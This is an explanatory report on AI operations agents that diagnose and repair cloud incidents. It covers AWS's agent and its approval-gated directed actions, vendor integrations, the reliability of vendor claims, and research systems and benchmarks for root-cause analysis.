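For most of its first year, the agent could investigate problems but not fix them. In June 2026, AWS said that the agent's tools couldn't change a customer's resources, except by opening tickets and support cases, and listed this limit as a safeguard against prompt injection. On 25 August, AWS introduced *directed actions*, which are operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform. According to AWS's *What's new*, read-only actions are available by default, but customers must enable actions that create or modify resources.

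Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature within days. An administrator has to register a role for the agent's actions and then switch the actions on. AWS's ready-made policy for that role is broad. It allows nearly everything in the account apart from most operations on identities, credentials and organisations. But the agent never holds all of these permissions at once. When an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources it affects. An operation *a* goes ahead only if

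a ∈ R ∩ L ∩ A and a ∉ D

R is the set of operations the role permits, L is AWS's list of operations the agent supports, and A is the set of operations the operator has just approved. D is the set of operations the agent refuses even if the role permits them and the operator approves. D includes deleting servers, databases and other resources, and changing the boundaries that limit the agent's permissions. It also includes passing a role to another service, because that service might then do things the agent isn't allowed to do.

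Takayama first broke a demonstration application by deleting the network rule that let it reach its database. The agent investigated and drafted a plan to restore the rule. The role permitted the operation, but it wasn't on AWS's list, so the agent couldn't carry it out. In the second scenario, the application had lost its connection through a network gateway, and the repair, adding a route, was on the list. The agent requested approval, Takayama gave it, and the agent added the route, after which the application recovered. Two staged faults can't establish a success rate, but they show that a customer needs to check both the role and AWS's list before counting on the agent for a given repair.

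Each approval applies to one operation, so approving a new route doesn't release other waiting changes. Software that passes on the decision can include the identifier of the paused tool call that needs approval, though AWS's programming reference page *ApprovalAction* lists this field as optional. CloudTrail records each approval and action under the operator who approved it. AWS therefore defines part of what A2A leaves undefined about the scope of an approval, but only for actions that go through AWS's own system.

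In November, AWS expanded the agent's directed actions in GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty, according to its *Document history*. The agent may therefore be able to make changes in another vendor's product as well as read from it, if the customer grants the necessary permissions. In December, AWS documented mitigation plans that an operator runs one stage at a time in a chat. The operator can stop a plan partway or have changes rolled back, and a person still has to do some steps by hand.

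On Zhao and colleagues' scale, the agent is an L2 investigator by default and an L3 supervised operator once a customer enables directed actions. This makes it a commercial example of L3, a level at which their survey had found no systems.

Customers can also build automation around the agent. AWS describes a pipeline in which a failed deployment triggers an analysis of the cause, a mitigation plan, a notice to the operator and a pull request (a proposed code change), all "without human initiation". AWS's coding agent, Kiro, writes the code. The change affects the live service only after it is merged and deployed. A person still decides if the repository requires a person to merge, but if passing automated tests is enough, the pipeline changes live systems by itself, although neither agent alone has permission to do so.

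### When the other side is an agent too

In June, AWS opened its agent to coding assistants and other software, which can use it through MCP or A2A (AWS, 2026). Customers can also attach their own agents as sub-agents. Since late August, an attached agent can run on a private network, so a bank, for example, could let AWS's agent query its database agent without exposing the database agent to the internet. AWS also lists support for a third agent protocol, ACP.

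The A2A standard leaves the meaning of its `tenant` field open, and AWS's guide uses tenants to distinguish the agent's chat interface from its investigation interface. Client software written for a vendor that uses the field to identify a customer would need adjusting. When a customer replaces an access token, chats created with the old one no longer appear through the remote connection, so a calling agent that relies on an earlier conversation for context would have to start again.

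On 1 December 2026, New Relic announced that Autopilot, its group of operations agents, can now work with AWS's DevOps agent, which could already read New Relic's data. TMCnet's *New Relic Unveils Agent-to-Agent Integration with AWS DevOps Agent* (2026), which carries the company's press release, says the agents can "autonomously investigate incidents together". According to DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution*, they exchange application metrics, events, logs and traces, as well as AWS's change histories, access policies and information about its managed services.

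In the payment incident, Autopilot might report that requests are delayed waiting for memory, and AWS's agent might match the start of the delay to a deployment. A single agent with access to both sets of data could do the same. A second agent is worth having if New Relic's is better at interpreting New Relic's data, for instance at recognizing which readings are usually misleading. The drawback is that AWS's agent may then receive Autopilot's interpretation instead of examining the records itself. The integration is still in public preview, and the press release calls it "A2A collaboration", which might refer to the protocol or just be short for agent-to-agent.

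Other arrangements connect several vendors' products, but only one agent investigates. In an example from AWS, an engineer working by hand receives a ServiceNow ticket, pulls traces and metrics from Dynatrace, compares them with change records, updates the ticket and posts the findings to Slack. AWS's agent automates this work, while ServiceNow supplies the ticket and keeps the record. At Western Governors University, a large online university, Dynatrace's product automatically sends its problem records to AWS's agent and receives the findings. A single investigating agent may be enough for a customer who mainly wants an explanation attached to each ticket, and it leaves fewer agents to supervise.

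Attaching an agent that makes changes is riskier. AWS has published a design for repairing Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run packaged programs, with help from remote A2A agents. The design opens with an agent that doubles a program's memory when the program restarts after hitting its memory limit. AWS considers this a tidy fix at a quiet time and contrasts it with the same repair during a release. In the payment example, more memory would only postpone the next slowdown.

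AWS is also dividing its product into several agents. In December it added *specialists*, which the main agent consults on particular subjects. The networking and cloud-cost specialists are in preview. An earlier cost product, the FinOps Agent, investigates unusual spending and recommends savings but doesn't apply them, as TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) reports. An engineer therefore sees a mistaken recommendation, such as one to shut down an idle server, before it takes effect.

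NeuBird, which sells only operations agents, launched Incident Command at re:Invent. In this product, an agent acts as incident commander, the person who normally coordinates the response, and calls in people when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president told theCUBE, a video outlet and paid media partner of re:Invent, that the agent can find, build and roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's approvals (Stevens, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, 2026). Since nobody can read and approve a patch in milliseconds, the claim can be true only if the customer has approved that kind of patch in advance or NeuBird doesn't count the time spent waiting for approval.

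The levels in this table apply Zhao and colleagues' scale to the vendors' descriptions.

| Product | What starts it | What it can read | What it can change | Approval by default | Protocols and links | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent, default settings | Alarms, tickets, questions, other agents | AWS accounts and connected products | Opens tickets and support cases, posts findings | None for investigating | MCP, A2A, ACP, webhooks | L2 |
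| AWS Ops Agent with directed actions | An operator's request | The same | Supported operations in AWS and in some connected products | A person approves each change | The same | L3 |
| AWS FinOps Agent (preview, June 2026) | Schedules, events, questions | Cost data and CloudTrail | No infrastructure; sends recommendations to engineers | Nothing to approve | Links to tools such as Jira | L2 |
| New Relic Autopilot with AWS's agent (preview) | Production incidents | Application telemetry, AWS change history and access policies | The announced joint work is investigation only | None for investigating | Agent-to-agent link | L2 |
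| NeuBird Incident Command | Alerts, newly published vulnerabilities | A live map of the customer's services | Builds and rolls out patches | Depends on the customer's policy | The customer's build and deployment systems | L3 or L4, depending on that policy |

### Do the agents shorten outages?

When AWS made its agent generally available, it said customers and partners in the preview had reported up to 75% lower mean time to resolution (the average time to resolve an incident), 80% faster investigations and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. AWS didn't say how many customers or incidents these figures cover, what it compared them with, or who decided whether a diagnosis was correct.

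The figures are also inconsistent. AWS also says that resolution is three to five times faster, but five times faster would require cutting the time by 80%, more than the stated maximum of 75%. The same announcement reports a 77% improvement at one customer, also above the maximum. AWS probably combined reports from customers who had measured different things.

AWS introduced directed actions only after the preview had ended, so the savings presumably came from faster investigation, with people still making the repairs. Suppose the agent cuts investigation time by 80% and everything else takes as long as before. For total resolution time to fall by 75%, engineers must have been spending about 94% of each outage looking for the cause. This is possible for an obscure configuration error, but much less likely for an overloaded service that needs an hour to recover after the rollback. If investigation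 took up half of the outage, the same agent would shorten it by 40%.

The uncertainty in the accuracy figure depends heavily on the number of incidents. If the agent had been right in 16 cases out of 17, AWS could report 94%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 99%. With 1,600 right out of 1,700, it would run from about 93% to 95%. The figure also depends on what counts as correct, however large the sample. One reviewer might accept "the payment service" as the root cause, while another might require the agent to identify the missing cache limit.

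AWS's customer accounts contain more detail. At Western Governors University, the agent traced a disruption to the configuration of a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand, and the team resolved the incident in 28 minutes. The university had estimated that this would take two hours without the agent. The 77% improvement comes from comparing this one incident with that estimate, although AWS presents it as an improvement in mean resolution time. The university's director of technical operations said that the agent's metrics matched what the team saw. According to AWS, the relevant knowledge was in internal documentation that nobody had found, so searching such documents quickly may be a large part of the agent's value.

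Zenchef, which makes restaurant software, had a fault that affected customers during a company hackathon, when few engineers were free. The agent ruled out a login problem, looked at recent deployments, and found a permissions error on a server. The investigation took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with an estimated one to two hours by hand. AWS calls this a reduction of roughly 75%, but based on those ranges it could be anywhere from 50% to 83%, and the times cover only the investigation. T-Mobile and Granola, which makes note-taking software, praise the agent without giving any times. AWS published all four accounts and had little reason to include one from a customer whom the agent had misled.

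AWS suggests that customers test the agent by giving it an incident from the past 30 days and comparing its result with what their team found. For a fair comparison, they would have to hide the old ticket, the chat about it and any later fix in the code, since the agent may have access to all three and could find the answer there. They should also include incidents that the team took a long time to solve or never solved. Since October, the product has also offered its own assessment of finished investigations, rating each as helpful or not helpful. This may help catch weak reports, but it isn't an independent check because AWS provides both the assessment and the agent.

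### How many companies let agents act?

AWS cites a July 2026 survey by the research firm IDC in which 95% of enterprises ran at least one agent-enabled workflow in production. AWS doesn't name a sponsor for the survey. The figure covers every kind of work, so a company whose agent only summarises customer complaints counts the same as one whose agent restarts servers. The share that let operations agents make changes could be anywhere below 95%.

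Other surveys cover related topics. New Relic's report on AI coding found that 78% of leaders had seen more incidents after deploying AI-generated code, even though 94% had rated the code as higher quality at review. Those incidents may explain some of the demand for operations agents, but New Relic sells such agents and has an interest in the result. A survey published in April by SANS, a security training organisation, found that non-human identities (accounts that belong to software) had grown sharply at 76% of organisations, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). The number of accounts doesn't show what their owners allow them to do.

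Until 25 August 2026, customers couldn't use the built-in tools in AWS's agent to change their AWS resources, and they now have to enable such changes. Any customer who automated repairs before then must have used custom tools or other software. When the agent became generally available, T-Mobile, which had worked with AWS on the design from the start, said it was still piloting it.

At AWS's re:Invent conference, two large companies described a cautious approach to agents in general. Delta Air Lines said its agents currently work under human supervision, and that it had built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. Cox Automotive had paused its wider rollout of AI to build identity controls and guardrails first. AWS was unlikely to feature companies that had given up on agents or regretted letting them run unsupervised.

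## How does an agent work out what is broken?

An agent investigates a fault in a loop. It looks at the evidence so far, updates its list of possible causes and chooses another query, until it can name a cause or has to hand the problem to a person. Each pass is one decision under Zhao and colleagues' rule, dₜ ~ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P). The rule lists what a decision should depend on, from the candidate causes (Bₜ) to the agent's permissions (P), but it doesn't include a method for choosing a good query. That choice depends on how the agent prepares its evidence and compares causes.

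### Turning telemetry into facts

An agent can learn little from a reading such as "memory 91%" without the program it belongs to, the time it was taken and the normal value. Zhao and colleagues recommend that every fact include the component, signal, time range, normal value, the query that produced it and how reliable it is, with a link to the original record. In the payment case, a fact might read: "Payment service, release 4.2: garbage collection took 40% of processor time from 02:10 to 02:20, against 3% at the same time yesterday."

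The record should include the release number, because log formats change between releases and an agent could mistake a new message format for new behaviour. It should also note gaps in the data, because a component that emits a lot of telemetry gives the agent more chances to find something odd, and so can look more suspicious than one that emits almost nothing.

Language models handle text better than long columns of noisy numbers, so ordinary software often converts the numbers to text first. *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs standard anomaly detection on the metrics and gives the model a text description of the results. Preparing data for the model can also lose evidence. The tools in *RCAgent* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) drop log messages below the "warning" level to save space. A message that release 4.2 has been installed would normally be below that level,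 so an agent with this filter would need to get the deployment history elsewhere.

### Why the loudest alarm may come from a victim

In the dependency graph for the payment incident, checkout calls payment, and payment calls a database. Problems can spread in both directions, because slow responses delay the callers and retries add load to the services being called.

Suppose a checkout request normally takes 0.15 seconds, with 0.1 seconds spent on a payment call and 0.05 on checkout's own work. The payment service then hangs, and checkout makes four attempts, each timing out after one second. Each payment call now takes 10 times as long as usual, but the checkout request takes 4.05 seconds, which is 27 times as long. A tool that ranks services by how far they are from normal would put checkout first, even though checkout's code is working as designed. The database may also raise an alarm,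 because each retry that gets through can send it more queries.

To trace a fault beyond the most prominent alarm, the agent has to separate the time a service spends on its own work from the time it spends waiting for other services. Checkout spends nearly all of its 4.05 seconds waiting for payment, so the agent then checks payment in the same way.

A map that shows only services and their calls leaves out releases, so the agent won't find a release there. Zhao and colleagues want the map to include versions, owners and recent changes too, and to stay current as programs move between machines. They also cite comparative research that found no single best method for inferring causes from such data. In that research, methods that worked on synthetic systems often did poorly on real ones. They therefore recommend using a causal graph as a starting assumption that engineers can inspect.

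### Choosing the query that separates the causes

The agent has now found that payment calls have been slow since 02:10. Release 4.2 could be responsible, but so could a slow database or a surge of customers. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping several hypotheses open. For each, they recommend recording the evidence for and against it, the symptoms it leaves unexplained, and the observation that would best distinguish it from the others. Otherwise the agent tends to let the first plausible explanation determine every later query.

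Suppose the team has installed release 4.2 on only half of the payment servers. Some queries would then return different answers depending on which of the three causes is the real one, while others would return the same answer regardless.

| Query | If release 4.2 is the cause | If the database is slow | If traffic has surged |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many requests reach the payment service? | More than usual, because of retries | More than usual, because of retries | More than usual, because of customers and retries |
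| Where do slow payment calls spend their time? | Inside the payment service | Waiting for the database | Inside the payment service |
| Are the servers on the old release slow too? | No | Yes | Yes |

Counting requests is useless here, and an agent could easily mistake the extra requests for extra customers. Traces would point to the database, and a comparison of the old and new servers would point to the release.

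A standard way to compare queries is by *expected information gain*, the amount of uncertainty that a query should remove on average. If pᵢ is the probability of cause i, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the expected gain from a query q is

Gain(q) = H − Σᵣ P(r) · H(after result r)

where r runs over the query's possible results. Suppose the agent gives the release a probability of 50%, because it went out shortly before the trouble, and the other two causes 25% each. H is then 1.5 bits. Comparing the servers settles the matter half of the time, and otherwise leaves two equally likely causes, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average left over is 0.5 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. The same calculation gives about 0.81 bits for the traces and zero for the request count. If the queries cost about the same, the agent should compare the servers first.

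Real results are noisier than those in the table, since retries might overload the old servers too. Suppose that only the new servers are slow in 90% of cases when the release is at fault, and in 5% of cases otherwise. Seeing this pattern would raise the probability that the release is at fault from 50% to about 95%. If all the servers were slow, the database and the surge would become the most likely causes, and the agent would pull the traces next.

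Language models usually choose a query by writing out their reasoning, without doing this calculation. Zhao and colleagues still want agents to record which hypothesis each query tests and how much they expect to learn from it. A reviewer could then tell whether an investigation failed because it was badly run or because nobody could have diagnosed the incident with the available data.

The arithmetic also assumes that the true cause is on the list and that there is only one cause. The list might omit an expired certificate at an outside card processor, for example, and two causes could combine, as when a surge of customers fills the unbounded cache sooner than normal traffic would. An agent therefore has to leave some probability for "something else" and "more than one of these".

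The agent should stop investigating once the evidence distinguishes the most likely cause from the other two. A convincing explanation isn't enough, because a language model can write one for any of the three. If no practical query can distinguish them, the agent should escalate and state which evidence is missing. Zhao and colleagues would count that as a correct outcome.

### A fixed collector followed by a model

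The simplest way to use a language model in diagnosis is to let engineers decide in advance what data to collect. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes RCACopilot, which Microsoft built this way. For each type of alert, engineers write a *handler*, a decision tree of queries. The handler for emails stuck in a queue, for example, checks whether the problem is a known one, groups the program's threads by what they are doing, and uses the most common error message to pick the next step.

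In one incident, a server couldn't look up the addresses of other machines. The error log recorded only that the host was unknown, but the handler had also counted the network sockets in use. A single program held 14,923 of the 15,276, and the server had run out of ports.

The language model comes in after the handler has finished. It shortens the collected data to about 120 words, and the system then looks for similar past incidents with this formula:

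similarity(a, b) = e^(−0.3·|tₐ − t_b|) / (1 + distance(a, b))

The distance measures how much the texts of the two incidents differ, and t is the date. With t in days, an incident from ten days ago gets about 5% of the weight of an equally similar one from today. Chen and colleagues favour recent incidents because 94% of the recurring ones came back within 20 days. The model receives five past incidents with different causes and picks the one that most likely shares its cause with the new incident, or answers "unseen incident". About a quarter of the 653 incidents in their data had a cause that was new at the time, so "unseen incident" is often the correct answer.

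Those incidents came from a year of Microsoft's email delivery service. Chen and colleagues used three quarters of them as past cases and tested the system on the rest. It scored 0.766 on micro-F1, which counts every incident equally and here roughly equals the share of correct labels. It scored 0.533 on macro-F1, which counts every category of cause equally, so it did worse on rare causes. The formula ignores which of two incidents came first. Unless Chen and colleagues split the data by date, the system could have used later incidents to diagnose earlier ones.

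Over 30 teams at Microsoft had used the collector, some for more than four years, but only the email team had also adopted the model's predictions. The design's drawback is that it collects only the data its handlers specify. If the engineer who wrote the handler for slow checkouts forgot to include the deployment history, RCACopilot would miss release 4.2.

### Free choice of tools

Wang and colleagues built RCAgent to let the model decide what to look at. It builds on ReAct, a common scheme in which a model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. They developed and tested RCAgent on an Alibaba Cloud platform that processes streams of data, using a month's history with 15,616 failed or otherwise abnormal jobs.

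Alibaba didn't want to send confidential data to an outside company, so RCAgent ran on Vicuna-13B, a small open model that fits on a single graphics processor. Much of the design compensates for the model's weakness. The tools take simple arguments, such as a job's identifier, so the model doesn't have to write database queries. Long results are stored separately, and the model gets only the beginning and a key it can use to pass the full text to another tool. The model also gets a warning if it repeats a call or tries to finish too early. Current models are far more capable and probably need less help.

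Two specialised tools run their own language models. One reads a piece of source code, suggests related code to read next, and continues until it finds nothing more of interest. In the payment incident, it might find the cache with no size limit. The other analyses logs and must quote the lines that support its conclusion. The software compares these quotes with the original log and rejects the conclusion if they don't match closely enough. This catches invented evidence, but the model can still misread a genuine line.

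When the agent is ready to report, it generates ten possible endings to its investigation by default and combines them. This takes much less computation than running ten investigations, but all ten endings start from the same evidence. If a release caused the fault and the agent never looked at the deployment history, most of the endings will probably miss that cause.

In Alibaba's tests, RCAgent did better than plain ReAct at finding root causes, solutions, evidence and the party responsible, according to automatic scores and human reviewers. Unlike RCACopilot, it can investigate a fault that no engineer anticipated, as long as one of its tools can access the evidence.

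### Search guided by written procedures

Flow-of-Action, a system by Pei and colleagues, gives the model written procedures but lets it depart from them. The system compares the symptoms with the titles of its standard operating procedures, and if none is close enough, the model writes a new one. The system then turns the procedure into a short program and runs it all at once, because models that carry out such steps one at a time tend to get distracted by the latest result. If the outcome matches a past incident, that incident points to a more specific procedure. For example, the system might first establish that there is a network problem, then check whether two parts of the network have lost contact.

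Several agents share the diagnosis. One suggests about five possible next steps, one uses the observations to work out the likely kind of fault, and one judges whether the cause is clear. A main agent uses their advice to decide what to do.

Pei and colleagues tested Flow-of-Action on Online Boutique, a demonstration shop made of more than ten microservices. They caused 90 incidents of nine types, such as overloaded processors, lost network packets and memory shortages. Flow-of-Action scored 64.01%, compared with 35.50% for ReAct. Each figure is the average of two scores, one for finding the faulty component and one for naming the type of fault, although Zhao and colleagues report the figures as localisation accuracy.

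| System | Language model | Location | Fault type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 13.11 | 25.22 | 19.17 |
| ReAct | GPT-4-Turbo | 47.67 | 23.33 | 35.50 |
| Flow-of-Action without its procedures | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.56 | 22.11 | 15.39 |
| Flow-of-Action | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.22 | 53.89 | 54.06 |
| Flow-of-Action | GPT-4-Turbo | 70.89 | 57.12 | 64.01 |

The procedures made most of the difference. The weaker model easily beat the stronger one using ReAct when it had the procedures, but the whole team of agents did worse than plain ReAct on the same model without them.

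Location accuracy is calculated as (correct − 0.1 × incorrect) / total, and a system may name up to three causes per incident. A system that names the right component along with two wrong ones still gets 0.8. Naming another component raises the expected score if it has more than a one in eleven chance of being right. This scoring may suit an engineer who wants a shortlist, but it would be too generous for an agent that will restart whatever it names.

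The test also favours known faults, because its nine types are all standard. Written procedures should be less of an advantage when a fault doesn't resemble anything in them. The scores don't require a full explanation either. In the payment incident, "memory shortage in the payment service" would identify both the component and the type of fault, but not the release that caused it.

### Is it the evidence or the reasoning?

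Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents with tools often beat assistants that only retrieve documents, more because the agents obtain additional evidence than because they reason better over the same evidence. They cite *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024), in which Roy, Zhang and colleagues tested a ReAct agent on records of real incidents and then, in a case study at Microsoft, gave an agent one team's own diagnostic tools.

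RCACopilot's results fit this conclusion. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised its score only from 0.761 to 0.766, while giving GPT-4 the summarised diagnostic data instead of just the alert raised it from 0.379 to 0.766. Adding text could also lower the score, which fell from 0.689 to 0.525 when Chen and colleagues added the alert to the unsummarised diagnostic data.

A better model mattered much more in Flow-of-Action's test than in RCACopilot's. Moving from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo raised the average score by 10 points for the agent with the procedures and by 16 points for ReAct. A likely reason for the difference between the tests is that RCACopilot's engineers had already chosen the evidence, whereas the models in Flow-of-Action's test had to find it. If so, better reasoning helps a good deal, but mainly by leading the agent to make better queries. The two tests used different systems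 and models that are now old, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

### What reasoning can't recover

Suppose that release 4.2 is already on every payment server, nobody recorded garbage collection, and the request counter doesn't distinguish retries from new customers. The release and the surge now predict the same records. Bayes' rule shows what this does to the diagnosis, with E standing for the evidence:

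P(release | E) / P(surge | E) = [P(E | release) / P(E | surge)] × [P(release) / P(surge)]

If both causes make the evidence equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the investigation doesn't change the odds, which remain at two to one with the earlier probabilities. A more capable model might start from better odds, based on how often releases cause trouble in general, but these records can't provide any more information about this incident.

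While the fault lasts, an agent can gather other evidence by requesting a memory profile or a higher rate of traces. It can also read the code, as a system called COCA does when telemetry from the running program is missing. The code of release 4.2 would show that the cache can grow without limit, but not that it had filled up by 02:10. Some evidence disappears quickly. Restarting the payment service, for example, wipes its memory, so the agent can no longer inspect it.

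The records a system keeps can be incomplete. If it keeps a random 1% of traces and a fault affects 40 requests, there is a 67% chance that it keeps no trace of any of those requests. An agent that rules out a fault whenever it finds no trace of it would miss this one more often than not.

### When another vendor holds the evidence

The three vendors in the payment incident may each use a different name for the same thing. The cloud vendor might list a machine by a serial number, the monitoring product might call the program on it "payment-svc", and the change record might use "Payments API". Bilal and colleagues note that the information needed is often present but hard to find, partly because names are inconsistent and records are scattered. If the agent matches the wrong names, it may blame the payment release for a fault in another service.

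Differences between clocks can make a cause appear to come after its effect. Suppose release 4.2 starts at 02:09:30 and causes payments to slow down at 02:10:00. If the monitoring vendor's clock is a minute behind, its records put the slowdown at 02:09:00, half a minute before the release. An agent that trusts both clocks would wrongly rule out the release. It can correct the error if both vendors recorded the same event, such as a particular request, because the difference between the two timestamps gives the offset between the clocks. Averaging can also hide the order of events, because a metric stored as one value for every five minutes can't show whether a change came 30 seconds before or after a release.

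If two vendors sample traces independently, one keeping one in ten and the other one in a hundred, they will both keep their half of a request only once in a thousand times. Some products keep mainly slow or failed requests, which helps in finding faults but makes a service look worse than one whose traces are sampled at random. To compare the two services, the agent needs to know how each vendor selected its data.

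Most of these problems didn't arise in the tests of RCACopilot, RCAgent and Flow-of-Action, because each used telemetry from a single company's service or a single test system. So their results don't show how well an agent would diagnose the payment incident from three vendors' records.

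## How often are the diagnoses right?

In tests with known answers, recent agents name the faulty service in up to 90% of cases. When they must also name the kind of fault, the best scores are 86% on a small application and 68% on a larger one. Agents do much worse on slowdowns than on outright breakages. AWS claims 94% for its own agent, but this figure is unverified. Researchers usually know the right answer because they caused the fault themselves, often in a demonstration application.

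### Why the scores range from 11% to 90%

OpenRCA (2025), the usual early baseline, contains 335 failures and gives agents the logs, metrics and traces as files. In its reference agent, a planner tells an executor what to look for, and the executor writes and runs Python on the files. With Claude 3.5, this agent solved 11.34% of the cases. *EviRCA* (2026) criticises this design as costly and unstable because the model has to work through so much raw data. Its own system extracts the evidence with ordinary software and calls the model only for the final reasoning step.

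*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) identifies RCAFlow as having the strongest earlier result on OpenRCA. RCAFlow is a group of agents that plan using written workflows. It takes its procedures from a rule file that comes with OpenRCA's own agent, so its score reflects guidance prepared for this benchmark as well as the agents' reasoning.

A successor, OpenRCA 2.0, also tests whether agents can trace how a fault spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents scored 76.0% on identifying a correct root-cause service, but only 61.5% on following a verified path from cause to symptom. If both figures are shares of all attempts, about one in five correct answers came without a verified path. *DataTrace* (2026) also cites OpenRCA 2.0 as finding that many correct identifications are not grounded in the evidence.

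The 90% figure comes from Lu and colleagues' own test, which used 500 cases from RCABench, a set of faults in a demonstration ticket-booking application called TrainTicket. An agent only had to name the service at fault. With the model Qwen3.5-Plus, three general-purpose agents, including Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, scored between 77.6% and 79.6%. Five agents designed for root-cause analysis scored between 42.6% and 53.4%. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to the specialised agents' rigid workflows and restricted access to data, but note that they couldn't run every component of those agents.

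Changing the model mattered more than choosing among the three leading agents. ThinkDepth.ai, one of the three, scored 79.2% with Qwen at $0.21 per case and 90.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $4.64. The gap between the models was much wider when the faulty service was far from the one that raised the alarm. When it was four steps away, Sonnet found the source in 96.8% of cases and Qwen in 66.0%. At five steps, the figures were 85.7% and 57.1%, but judging by the percentages there were probably only 21 such cases, so Sonnet would have found the source in 18 and Qwen in 12.

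OpenRCA's reference agent scored 46.6% in the same test. Both the model and the task had changed since the earlier score of 11.34%, so the rise is not evidence of progress. OpenRCA's labels also include the reason for a fault and the time it began.

### What Cloud-OpsBench measured

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind RCAgent) requires agents to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. Its 754 cases cover 57 types of fault in two applications, OnlineBoutique with 11 microservices and TrainTicket with 41.

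Wang and colleagues classify AIOpsLab, ITBench and the 2026 test ORCA-bench as live tests. In these tests, the same fault can be more severe in one run than in another, so a difference in scores may not come from the agents. Cloud-OpsBench avoids this problem by recording each incident. Software injects a fault into a running Kubernetes cluster and checks that it has taken effect. It then runs twelve diagnostic tools on everything they can usefully examine and stores the results, on average 599 per case for OnlineBoutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket. Agents that later investigate the case choose their own queries, but the same query returns the same result for every agent.

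The table shows eight of the eleven models, all run in the same simple ReAct loop. "Right" means the agent identified both the component and the fault type correctly, and "complete" means it had collected all the evidence the benchmark requires for that diagnosis.

| Model | OnlineBoutique: right | OnlineBoutique: complete | TrainTicket: right | TrainTicket: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
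| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 62% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 64% | 62% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59% | 44% | 64% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 19% | 26% | 26% |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of fault. Wang and colleagues rated about half of the cases easy, such as a program that can't start because its image is missing. Events and error messages often show the cause of these faults directly. GPT-5 solved 88% of TrainTicket's easy cases and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, which are slowdowns in which every component can appear healthy. The best model on the hard cases, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved 29%. A memory leak in a new release, as in the payment incident, also belongs to the hard group. A team that fixes its easy faults without help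 and uses the agent only for the rest should therefore expect lower accuracy than the averages.

Agents in this test also received a list of the possible components and fault types. Real incidents come with no such list, and their causes may be new, as they often were in RCACopilot's data.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the gain from Qwen to Sonnet 4.6 suggests that newer models would score higher. The tested models solved so few of the hard cases that it is difficult to guess how much better newer models would do on them.

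### A right answer and a supported one

In one TrainTicket case, the login service can't reach its database. An agent finds port 34001 in the service's configuration, sees refused connections in the log, and confirms that nothing answers at that address. It correctly reports that the port is wrong, but never looks up the database's actual port, 3306.

If the port had been right and the database had crashed, the agent would have found the same configuration, refused connections and failed test. Someone who acted on the diagnosis "wrong port" would then have changed a correct setting, and the service would have stayed offline even after the database came back. Even when the diagnosis is right, whoever makes the repair needs the correct port number. Looking up the database's port would have shown both whether the setting was wrong and what it should be.

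An engineer who receives this diagnosis can ask what the agent checked, or run the missing query. An agent from another vendor may receive only a field called `likelyCause` over A2A, which doesn't show whether the cause was verified or was a lucky guess. If the receiving agent has permission to change the configuration, it may act on the diagnosis in either case.

Wang and colleagues measure this by dividing the evidence for each case into *milestones*, facts that an agent has to establish. Take a case in which Kubernetes can't route traffic to a currency service. Kubernetes finds the programs behind a service by their labels, and here the service looks for a label that the programs don't have. The requirement is

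M₁ ∧ [M₄ ∨ (M₂ ∧ M₃)]

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". M₁ is the fact that the service has no programs behind it, M₂ is the set of labels it looks for, and M₃ is the set of labels the programs have. M₄ is a configuration file that shows both sets of labels, so an agent can read that file or look up each set separately. An agent that establishes M₁ and M₂ but never checks the programs' labels gets a coverage score of (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75. Its evidence is incomplete, even if it names the right cause.

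GPT-5 named the right cause without completing the evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases. Combining these figures with its other scores gives roughly the following breakdown.

| GPT-5's investigations | OnlineBoutique | TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|
| Right, evidence complete | 35% | 39% |
| Right, evidence incomplete | 33% | 29% |
| Wrong, evidence complete | 4% | 2% |
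| Wrong, evidence incomplete | 28% | 30% |

GPT-5's diagnoses were right about 90% of the time on OnlineBoutique and 96% on TrainTicket when it had gathered complete evidence, and about half the time when it hadn't. Someone who saw only the final answers would estimate its accuracy at 68% whether or not the evidence was complete.

A team can't calculate this score during an incident, because setting the milestones for a case requires knowing the cause. The team can still require an agent to show the observation that confirms the mechanism before anyone acts. How much that helps depends on the model. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, was right in only about 60% of the OnlineBoutique cases where it had gathered all the evidence.

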